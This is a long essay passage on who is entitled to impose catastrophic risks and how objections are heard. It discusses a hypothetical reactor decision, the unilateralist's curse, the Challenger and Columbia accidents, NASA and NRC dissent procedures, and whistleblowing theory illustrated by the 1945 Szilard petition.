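The country could therefore have parliament set the highest acceptable risk, perhaps at the break-even figure of 4%, and have the board estimate whether the reactor's risk exceeded it. This would prevent the minister from changing the estimate to suit her policy and the board from imposing its own dread of accidents. Since the limit depends on the alternatives to running the reactor, parliament would also need someone other than the ministry to check those alternatives.

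### Asking the people at risk

None of these arrangements requires anyone to consult the people put at risk. The American philosopher Robert Nozick held that individual rights limit what anyone may do for the general good, but he found risk difficult to fit into his theory. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked how small a chance of harm can violate someone's rights. If any chance does, almost nobody may drive a car. Otherwise there must be a threshold, and a theory of rights does not determine where it is.

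Nozick also considered allowing people to impose harm if they pay compensation. He objected that everyone would then live in fear, and those who escaped harm would get nothing for their fear. Families near the reactor could spend a winter afraid and receive no payment because the reactor vessel didn't fail.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also starts from a right not to have risks imposed by others. But he argues that requiring the actual consent of everyone exposed to a risk would give each person a veto and bring society to a standstill. He proposes instead that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but most people benefit from a system that allows driving.

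Taken on its own, running the reactor is bad for the people downwind because it raises their chance of dying fivefold. It might still pass Hansson's test if people elsewhere accepted similar dangers for these residents' benefit, such as living below a dam, or if the ministry provided enough evacuation buses to cut the risk. The test gives the residents a claim on the ministry without letting any one of them force a shutdown that would black out the country. Patients who rely on electrical equipment at home could make a similar claim before a shutdown, since they have not consented to that either.

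### Across borders and generations

Suppose a release would drift into a neighbouring country and make land there uninhabitable for 200 years. The minister's authority comes from her own citizens, and foreigners never entrusted her with what Locke calls prerogative. Even if her parliament debates the risk as carefully as Scarry would like, the neighbours have no vote in it. The board's estimate of the danger is as relevant to them as to the minister's citizens, but they did not appoint the board.

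A neighbouring government can speak for its living citizens, and it could agree in advance with the country running the programme on limits, inspections and compensation, but nobody can ask people who will be born in a century for their consent. Locke argued that a person cannot give somebody else the power to destroy him, because he has no right to destroy himself. If Locke is right, a person can hardly give somebody else the power to destroy his descendants.

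Hansson's test can still apply when consent is impossible, because one can ask whether a policy leaves later generations better off. They might inherit power lines, hospitals and a stable country as well as contaminated land. But a minister can easily imagine future people who agree with her, which again makes her the judge in her own cause. A guardian independent of the ministry could argue for future generations. The guardian would also have to consider the consequences of stopping the programme, since later generations would inherit any defeat or economic ruin that followed.

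### The unilateralist's curse

When a risk crosses borders, several governments or laboratories may be able to impose it. Suppose five parties can each launch a project that would do harm, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With 20 parties, it would be 88%.

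Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if each of *N* parties has probability *p* of mistakenly judging a project worthwhile, the chance that it goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. They compare this to auctions. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the party that launches a project tends to be the one that overestimated its value most.

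In the model, every party wants what is best for everyone, their errors are independent and not biased towards action, and the project's value is the same whoever launches it. The curse can therefore arise without selfishness or a race. If the parties all relied on the same flawed intelligence report, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the chance of a launch would be closer to 10% than to 41%. Rivalry or profit could raise that chance by making each party more likely to misjudge the project.

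Bostrom and his colleagues suggest Joseph Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939, years before he resigned from the Manhattan Project, Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. Other physicists may have kept quiet too. After the war began, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb. Bostrom and his colleagues say this set off the British atomic project, but they do not claim to know whether he was wrong.

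They propose three kinds of remedy:

- The parties can share their evidence and reasoning, though this may not produce agreement and may itself spread dangerous information.
- Each party can demand a larger expected benefit before acting, on the assumption that it is the most optimistic of the group. This works without communication, but each party has to estimate how many others there are.
- Each party can keep its own opinion but leave the decision to an existing law, a vote or a chosen decision-maker. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines, which they did at a conference the following year.

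Voting helps a great deal if the model's assumptions hold. The table gives the chances of a mistake for five parties, each with a 10% chance of misjudging a project in either direction.

| Who must approve the project | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project does not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one party | 41% | 0.001% |
| One party chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
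| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row shows the opposite problem. When every party has a veto, one mistaken pessimist can stop a project that would have done good. Bostrom and his colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If each of the half a million people downwind of the reactor had a veto, somebody would almost certainly use it, however safe the reactor was. A government that could block the training of AI models would hold a single veto, so the chance of a mistaken veto would depend only on how often that government is wrong.

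A veto is still sensible when mistakes in one direction are much worse than mistakes in the other. The table shows only how often mistakes occur, but one mistake may cause half a million deaths and another a year's delay.

It also matters who votes. A vote among the countries able to launch a project leaves out those that decided years ago not to develop that ability because they thought the project was a bad idea, so the remaining voters will tend to favour going ahead. Bostrom and his colleagues also imagine a case in which two of the three parties able to carry out a project approve of it, but nearly all of the millions affected oppose it. They suggest that there may be moral grounds for giving those millions a vote, but leave the question open.

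Critics doubt that people should conform so readily. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on GreaterWrong, notes that Bostrom and his co-authors themselves admit that history does not clearly support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, the former RAND analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that successful rebels may be more memorable than failed ones, and that many societies have discouraged independent thought too much for other reasons. Ellsberg's case is also less relevant to dangerous programmes than it looks, because his leak did not impose a technical risk of catastrophe on the public.

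### Secrets that protect the public and secrets that protect the programme

People can't deliberate, vote or consent without knowing what they are deciding about. A government may have good reason to keep a weapon's design from a rival, or details of a virus from a terrorist, but if it publishes nothing, it can claim to act for the public while the public has no way to object. Truman, for instance, wanted to decide on the hydrogen bomb before any public debate.

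Scarry's example is the American government's secret fallout shelters. Officials built one for Congress, and most members did not know they had paid for it. Honig notes that plans to evacuate leaders would depend on ordinary people letting them through traffic, although nobody had told those people about the plans or asked for their consent. Switzerland, by contrast, held a referendum in 2003 on whether to keep its shelter system, which is meant for the whole population.

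Secrecy can also make the unilateralist's curse worse. If a laboratory does not know that four others have considered and rejected the same experiment, it will not suspect that it is the most optimistic of the five. But sharing information is also risky. In the late 1970s staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism, because they thought nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a security elite. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had kept it secret.

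A government can often disclose the danger without the design. The energy ministry could publish the board's estimate of 1 in 100, the expected deaths and the alternatives it has considered, while keeping the plant's defences against sabotage secret. If even that would help an enemy, a parliamentary committee with security clearance could examine the evidence, and the government could publish the decision once it was safe to do so. This is a weaker check than open debate, particularly if the ministry chooses the committee's members or the evidence they see. The ministry would be protecting the programme rather than the country if it hid the board's estimate only because it would otherwise lose the vote.

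### Being right and being entitled to decide

Suppose the minister secretly runs the reactor against the board's advice, and there is no release by spring. On the original figures, running it was expected to save 1,500 lives. Her choice may have been the best available, but she had no right to make it alone. Suppose instead that parliament hears everyone, including the people downwind, and votes to run the reactor. If the figures it relied on turn out to contain a mistake, parliament chose badly, but it was entitled to make the decision.

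These failures call for different remedies. Better inspections and forecasts might have prevented parliament's mistake, but they would not stop the minister from acting alone again. Evidence that she judged the risk correctly would not resolve the complaint against her. The lack of a release is only weak evidence that she did, since a release was unlikely anyway.

One objection is that following procedure could lead to 1,500 deaths. When there is no time to ask anyone, Locke's short-term discretion is a reasonable answer. The minister can act for a few days, say publicly that she is overriding the board, and ask parliament to approve or reverse her decision. If parliament refuses, she must shut the reactor down even if she still believes she is right. The judges in 1884 allowed for sympathy with Dudley and Stephens but did not give them the right to decide. They sentenced both men to death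 and left any mercy to the Crown, which reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

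## Advice, veto and burden of proof in spaceflight and nuclear power

Even if the safety board in the cracked-reactor case is right about the danger and entitled to decide, the reactor might still keep running. Whether an objection stops a programme depends on the overseer's powers, which side must prove its case, who appoints and pays the overseer, who hears appeals, and whether anyone has to record and publish an override.

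The spaceflight cases below involve schedule and prestige. No community would have perished if NASA had kept a shuttle on the ground, so its managers had no necessity argument to make. The cases are useful for studying procedure because investigators questioned the people involved and published their answers. Outsiders can therefore follow an objection from the engineer who raised it to the manager who set it aside.

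### What an overseer can do

The power to delay a decision until someone more senior rules on it is stronger than the advisory power the General Advisory Committee had, but weaker than a full veto. The value of a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. A month-long review gives the board what it wants for most of January if the reactor must stay shut until the ruling, but the ministry can easily wait if the reactor may keep running.

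When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses. A board would lose if it had to prove that the vessel would burst, as Hungary did over the dam, but so would a ministry that had to rule out a release. An adviser whose doubts the ministry must answer may therefore have more power than a board that must prove the danger before it can use its veto.

A minister who can replace the board's members has some influence over them, even if the law gives them a veto, and an appeal that ends with the same minister offers little protection. Publishing an override at least gives parliament somebody to question if the vessel fails. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, which compares dissent channels in US government agencies, finds that some agencies let dissenters appeal and others don't, and that some release almost no information about the dissents they receive.

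### The Challenger teleconference

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, and hot gas leaked through. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had tried to stop the launch. The Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructs what happened, largely from the participants' testimony.

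Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The coldest previous flight had been a year earlier, with an O-ring temperature that Thiokol calculated at 53°F (12°C). On that flight, gas had blown past the first ring and turned the grease behind it black. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing the joint with cold O-rings to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

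In a teleconference with NASA that began at 8:45 that evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either.

At that moment Thiokol could in practice veto the launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He said the new rule might ground the shuttle until April. The engineers' evidence had gaps. Gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and when asked to quantify his concern,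 Boisjoly said he couldn't.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again, with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision among themselves. Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended launching. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

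Thiokol had withdrawn its objection, so NASA did not formally override it. Thiokol faxed its new recommendation to NASA at Hardy's request. The officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still did.

### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. He objected to having to prove the launch unsafe, when engineers normally have to prove before a flight that they are ready. Lund likewise told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to Marshall, and that the roles switched that evening without his noticing. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

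The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Boisjoly that any proof that the cold would make all the booster joints fail would have been wrong, because five of them had not failed. There were six such joints, and the failure of one was enough to kill the crew.

The engineers also had better evidence than they presented. Of the 21 earlier launches at 61°F (16°C) or warmer, only four showed signs of O-ring damage, while every colder launch did. The engineers could have used this pattern to answer the point about the flight at 75°F, but they had only an afternoon to prepare their charts and concentrated on flights with damage. Under the usual burden of proof, a hasty presentation would have mattered less, because Mulloy would have needed evidence that a joint seals at 26°F. The coldest tests he cited were at 30°F (−1°C) and used a scaled test device instead of a real joint.

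Unlike Boisjoly, Lund and Mason described the managers' discussion as calm and rational, and Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to him. If he was right, bullying influenced the decision less than critics of NASA have supposed. But the reversed burden of proof would have had the same effect even if the managers were calm.

The objection also never reached Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Reinartz's deputy thought they should alert him, but Reinartz decided not to. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to discuss whether ships could recover the boosters from rough seas. He didn't mention the O-rings because he considered the question settled and a matter for his own level. Marshall's director, William Lucas, testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

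Recording the danger in writing did not stop the flights either. Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-ring seal as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and in July 1985 it placed a launch constraint on later flights because a seal had been damaged. Mulloy waived this constraint for six flights in a row. According to the commission, neither Aldrich nor his superior knew about the constraint or the waivers.

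### Whose estimate counts

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. He noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

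The engineers' figure implies a 63% chance of losing at least one shuttle in 100 flights, and the managers' figure implies a 0.1% chance. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one loss per 68 missions. Two losses are a small sample, and engineers redesigned the booster joint after the first, but if the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

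A legal limit on risk cannot prevent this kind of dispute. If Congress had forbidden any flight with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the shuttle would have failed the test by the engineers' estimate and passed it with a hundredfold margin by the managers'. Congress would also have had to specify whose estimate to use.

### Columbia and the independent authority

On 16 January 2003, during the launch of the shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers could not tell from film of the launch how much damage it had done, so they tried three times to get the Defense Department to take images of the shuttle in orbit. The head of the mission management team stopped the effort after finding nobody who would state a formal requirement for the images. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and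 the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had once again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. This time they were asking only for evidence that might have settled the question, not for anyone to stop, but the managers wanted proof of a problem before they would look for that evidence. Some managers also thought nothing could be done about a badly damaged wing, though the board later concluded that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew.

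The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under that arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived the constraint on his own boosters.

NASA created technical authorities, people outside a programme's management chain who oversee its engineering, its safety, or the health of its crew. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe them as implementing the board's recommendation, but they are less separate than the board wanted. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* explains that in some cases the programme manager has to agree to the appointment of the engineering authority, who may also serve as the project's systems engineering manager. NASA argued that this still provided an effective check. An authority who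 also works on the project knows it well, but may find it hard to judge a spacecraft they helped to engineer.

NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), an internal decision memo, shows that officials first recommended narrowing the scope of technical authority but left it unchanged after colleagues commented on the proposal. They also kept the existing independent funding model.

### How NASA handles dissent now

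Anyone at NASA who thinks a decision is wrong can use a process called formal dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines this as a substantive disagreement with a decision that a person judges to be against the agency's interests and important enough for prompt review by higher-level managers. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, guidance on an earlier version, excludes "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" and requires the dissenter to ask specifically that the disagreement be recorded and resolved.

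The two sides present the dispute jointly to the next level of management and notify the level above that. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal as far as the Administrator, who heads the agency. The managers' decision goes into the project's records. Under this process, Reinartz could not properly have kept such a dissent from Aldrich.

NASA's programme rules also require the relevant technical authorities to agree before a manager accepts a remaining safety risk, and the astronauts who would bear the risk must consent to it. A technical authority who refuses can delay a flight but cannot permanently block it, because the Administrator can settle the dispute. The Administrator also answers to the president and Congress for the schedule, and so has a reason to favour flying.

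**Starliner.** Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew with a crew in June 2024, taking the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. Several thrusters failed as it approached the station. Michigan Public (2026) describes months of deliberation over whether the astronauts should return in it. NASA announced on 24 August that they would not, saying that the uncertainty and the lack of agreement among experts did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. Starliner landed safely without them in September. The astronauts stayed on the station until the following March and came home in a SpaceX capsule.

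The burden of proof was again on those who wanted to fly, as Boisjoly thought it should be. Nobody had to show that the thrusters would fail, because disagreement among the experts was itself a reason to keep the crew off. The safe landing is only weak evidence that NASA was too cautious. NASA also had an alternative, as the managers in 1986 would have had if they had been willing to wait for a warmer day.

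But NASA was slow to admit how serious the flight had been. It published a 311-page investigation on 19 February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its gravest category. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* quotes the agency's reasons: the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the financial damage, both of which had occurred long before. Jared Isaacman, who had become Administrator in December, said NASA should have classified the flight this way from the start. ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026) reports that he blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on track.

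Wattles reported in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* that the investigation also criticised how NASA oversees its contractors. Isaacman did not blame only Boeing, saying in a NASA statement that the agency had accepted the spacecraft and launched two astronauts in it.

**Artemis II.** The uncrewed Artemis I mission flew around the Moon in 2022, and its Orion capsule came back with chunks of charred material missing from its heat shield. NASA decided to send four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II with the same type of shield, and to change the re-entry path so that the shield would lose less material. Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager, told National Geographic (*Artemis II's last test*) that he still expected the shield to lose some char, but much less than on Artemis I.

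Charles Camarda, a heat shield expert who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, thought this was unsafe. Isaacman invited him to a meeting at headquarters on 8 January 2026 with NASA's engineers, other outside experts and two reporters. Camarda writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that Isaacman opened by declaring the decision final, and that nobody let Camarda present his case. One of the reporters, in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*, describes the meeting more favourably, as an exercise in openness.

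Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had shared some of Camarda's doubts. TechSpot reports that they eased when he saw how closely NASA's model of cracking matched the Artemis I flight data and laboratory tests. Camarda replied that the model can show when cracks start but not the stresses that make them grow. According to a critic quoted by Scientific American, a different heat shield was possible but would have delayed the programme further.

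Camarda was an outside expert with no oversight post, so NASA did not have to give him a ruling. The meeting gave the public more information than the Challenger engineers' private discussion did, but if the decision really was final, the experts could not have stopped the launch even by finding a mistake.

### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors. Its employees can object to a draft through a process called non-concurrence. Once the agency has adopted a position, they can contest it with a differing professional opinion. The NRC (2023) directive on these opinions expects people to try informal discussion first, then sets out these steps, with a goal for each in business days:

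1. A programme manager screens the written opinion (10 days).
2. The manager may bring the two sides together to look for a quick settlement (10 days).
3. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list the dissenter provides (10 days).
4. The panel investigates and reports (75 days).
5. A senior official decides and gives reasons (30 days).

The total is 135 business days, or about six months. An employee can then appeal to the agency's top manager, or to the commissioners if the office concerned reports to them. The goal for completing an appeal is another 77 business days. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal.

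The panel's review is fairly independent, because its chair normally comes from another office and cannot be the dissenter's supervisor. But the panel's findings are not binding, and the head or deputy head of the office that produced the disputed position, who has a reason to defend it, normally makes the first decision.

Six months is too slow for some safety questions. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum 2017), a critical account, explains that the reactor's licence allowed it to run for 10 days with one generator out of service. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and the NRC agreed. Staff filed differing professional opinions against these approvals. An answer after 135 business days would have come months after the 62 days ended. Under the 2023 directive, senior officials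 are to act when an opinion reports an immediate danger to the public, but filing one does not automatically suspend anything.

In March 2026 the NRC sharply cut its target times for resolving staff dissents, to 11 to 21 business days for differing professional opinions and 11 to 15 for non-concurrences, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff who review a dissent will work on nothing else, and a screening tool will rank each dissent by its importance to safety. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that past cases had been slow and that many were "not all that safety significant". In two trials, the NRC resolved non-concurrences in an average of 7.5 business days.

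Faster answers help dissenters as well as licence applicants. A ruling within 21 business days would have come while the Palo Verde reactor was still running on one generator. The screening is riskier, because the dissenter and the agency often disagree about how important a problem is. Mulloy, for example, would have ranked the O-rings as routine.

The NRC's employees use the two processes about ten times a year or less, among thousands of decisions. There seems to be no public count of how often they change a decision. A tally of formal rulings would mislead, because dissenters who win the argument in early talks withdraw their opinions before a ruling. In a recent paper to the commissioners proposing changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff disclosed that someone had filed a non-concurrence about the new test for deciding which inspection findings are more than minor. The dissent did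 not prevail. The commissioners approved a revised test on 25 March 2026, as NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records.

### The case against a strong veto

Delay can cause harm, which is a reason not to give every overseer a veto. A long dispute at a regulator over a minor fault can keep a sound power station idle, and in the cracked-reactor case each week without the reactor leads to about 100 deaths.

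Giving more parties a veto also makes false alarms more likely, as in the example of five parties who must all approve a project. If each of NASA's three kinds of technical authority could permanently forbid a flight, one mistaken objection would be enough to stop a safe one. Overseers already lean towards caution because people seldom blame them for missions that never happened.

A less obvious drawback is that nobody feels responsible. Before the Challenger launch, contractors certified their parts and managers at each level endorsed the certificates, but the commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of this paperwork. Hardy's promise not to launch over Thiokol's objection, though it sounds cautious, also let him leave the final judgement to Thiokol. Lucas relied on being told that everybody agreed.

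A veto can even make an objection more likely to be withdrawn. NASA would not fly without Thiokol's consent, so the launch could go ahead only if Thiokol withdrew its objection, which four managers did in half an hour. If the engineers had only been able to advise, but with a guaranteed way to reach Aldrich, their objection could have stood, and he would have had to override it in his own name to launch. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

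Supporters of vetoes can reply that advice is easy to ignore, as Truman's advisers found. If an adviser has no power to delay a restart, the reactor may be running again before anyone reads the report. A reasonable compromise is for an objection to halt the disputed step until a named senior official, who does not run the programme, overrules it in writing, with reasons. The official should have a deadline, of hours or days if waiting is itself dangerous. This would work less well where the official already serves the programme's interests, or where everyone senior depends on its success.

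The table compares the mechanisms in this section. The entries for the NRC's differing professional opinions follow the 2023 directive.

| Mechanism | What an objection can stop | Who can overrule it | Record of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's launch recommendation, 1986 | The launch, because Marshall would not fly without Thiokol's consent | Thiokol's own managers | A fax recommending launch, which did not report the engineers' continuing opposition |
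| Requests for images of Columbia, 2003 | Nothing | Mission managers | No formal ruling |
| NASA technical authority | Acceptance of a safety risk, until higher managers rule | Higher managers, up to the Administrator | Written decision in the project's records |
| NASA formal dissent | Nothing automatically, but higher managers must review the decision | Higher managers, up to the Administrator | Written decision in the project's records |
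| Outside experts on Artemis II, 2026 | Nothing | The Administrator | No formal ruling, though reporters attended the meeting |
| NRC non-concurrence | Nothing automatically, but managers must consider it before adopting a draft | Managers responsible for the document | The final paper may describe the dissent, as in 2026 |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Nothing automatically, but the agency must review its position | The responsible office's head, then the top manager or the commissioners on appeal | Written decision with reasons; if the dissenter asks for publication, managers decide whether to release the file |

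## What overruled objectors can do

Suppose the minister overrules the reactor safety board in writing, gives her reasons and keeps the reactor running. An engineer on the board who still thinks this is wrong can comply, keep objecting inside the government, refuse to take part, resign, or tell the public.

An overruled objector is often right to comply. If parliament was entitled to decide and heard her objection, she has no right to a further say in the decision. She has more reason to act if somebody hid or softened the objection before it reached parliament.

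Refusing a task may achieve little at the time. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Challenger launch site, would not sign the company's recommendation to launch. This kept his name off a claim he didn't believe, but Joe Kilminster signed instead and the launch went ahead.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided the responses of dissatisfied customers and employees into exit (leaving) and voice (complaining to change things). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to complain. The threat of exit strengthens a complaint if managers would miss the person. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

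Hirschman thought it was particularly difficult to leave an organisation that can harm outsiders. Unlike a customer who leaves a bad shop and is rid of it, an engineer who leaves a reactor's safety board still lives in the country the reactor may contaminate. As the programme becomes more dangerous, she may feel more strongly that she has to stay to prevent the worst.

He thought this had happened to American officials who doubted the Vietnam War. He drew on an account by James Thomson, a former White House aide, who described how President Johnson's circle made the doubters official dissenters. George Ball of the State Department became the in-house devil's advocate. Ball could state his objections and his colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, while the war continued.

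Going public is also a form of voice, aimed at people outside the organisation, who learn nothing about the objection from a silent resignation like Rotblat's from Los Alamos.

### When going public is permitted or required

The American philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions for whistleblowing in the early 1980s. An employee may go public if:

1. the organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
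2. she has reported the threat to her immediate superior and explained her moral concern;
3. her superior has done nothing effective, and she has exhausted the internal procedures, up to the board of directors if necessary.

She has a duty to go public if two further conditions hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer;
5. she has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

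Michael Davis, another American philosopher, objected in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996) that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer, for example, testified about Challenger after the crew had died. Davis instead based the duty to blow the whistle on complicity. On his account, an employee must reveal what she learned through her work if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily, believes it is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and believes her own work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true, but she need not expect to prevent any harm. On this view, Boisjoly had a duty to testify because his silence would have helped his employer mislead the investigators.

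Neither theory easily covers an objector who cannot prove the danger and whose disclosure might help a rival. For example, an engineer at a weapons laboratory might suspect that a safety device on a new warhead is unreliable because of two odd test results, which her managers dismiss as noise. The drawings that explain her worry would also help a rival build the warhead.

If De George's first condition requires certainty that harm will follow, she is not permitted to go public at all. If a serious risk is enough, she may go public once she has taken her concern to every superior, but she has no duty to, because two odd results would not convince an impartial observer. His conditions also cover only the harm the organisation does, so they would allow her to publish the drawings. They should also require that the disclosure not be expected to do more harm than it prevents.

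Under Davis's theory, an overruled engineer's duty to disclose a defect depends on whether the device is defective, which nobody knows. But she may be able to prove a different wrong. If her managers told the government that all their engineers approved of the device, she can show that this was false without showing that the device will fail. Revealing that an unanswered objection exists would help a rival very little. Davis also allows her to tell a representative of the public, so she could take the drawings to a legislator with security clearance. If the programme's allies control all of these routes, she has to weigh the danger from the device against the help she would give the rival, and neither theory includes a method for doing so.

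### The Franck report and Szilard's petition

Scientists on the Manhattan Project faced similar limits in 1945. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist Arthur Compton soon told staff at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago about this conclusion, and a group led by James Franck began to study the bomb's use.

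*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) asked for a demonstration of the bomb before any attack on a city. The seven-member group behind it included Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb effort in 1939. The report's summary predicted that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, and that an arms race was certain without effective international control.

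Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The Interim Committee's scientific advisers (Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence) replied that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". On 21 June the committee reaffirmed its decision. The objectors lost, but people with influence over the decision had considered their alternative in time and given a reason for rejecting it.

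Szilard then tried to reach President Truman directly. An early version of his petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), dated 3 July, asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in that phase of the war. It attracted 59 signatures, and Szilard rewrote it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, the signers wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. They noted that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on the United States during the war.

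Seventy people in Chicago, including Szilard, signed his July 1945 petition on the atomic bomb. Howard Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, counted 67 signatures from the project's Oak Ridge site, including his own, though other accounts give different totals. The army stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge because it implied the project had a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures.

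Colleagues persuaded Szilard to send the petition through official channels, and on 19 July he gave it to Compton. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who forwarded it to General Groves on 25 July. The same day, the War Department ordered the air force to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. The petition reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still in Europe, and Stimson's assistant put it in the secret file. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

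No one who handled Szilard's petition rejected it, and Nichols recommended sending it to the president, partly because this would help confine the scientists to "proper channels". But the petition took 13 days to get from Compton to Stimson's office. An immediate refusal would have been better for Szilard, because he could then have looked for another route. To prevent this kind of delay, a channel for objections needs a deadline that falls before the disputed decision, and the decision-maker has to confirm that the objection has arrived.

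A faster channel might not have changed the outcome. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, dissented from the Interim Committee's recommendation to attack without warning and resigned on 1 July. According to an account that Gest quotes, Bard then met Truman and argued that the naval blockade made an all-out invasion of Japan unnecessary. Truman assured Bard that he had considered the question carefully.

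In the *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard told colleagues that it was important to go on record, however small the chance of influencing events. He noted that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest, even though protesting would have put those Germans' lives and liberty at risk. De George would not call speaking out a duty when success was so unlikely. Davis's theory is closer to Szilard's view because these scientists had helped to build the weapon. However, they wanted to persuade the president rather than expose a secret to the public.

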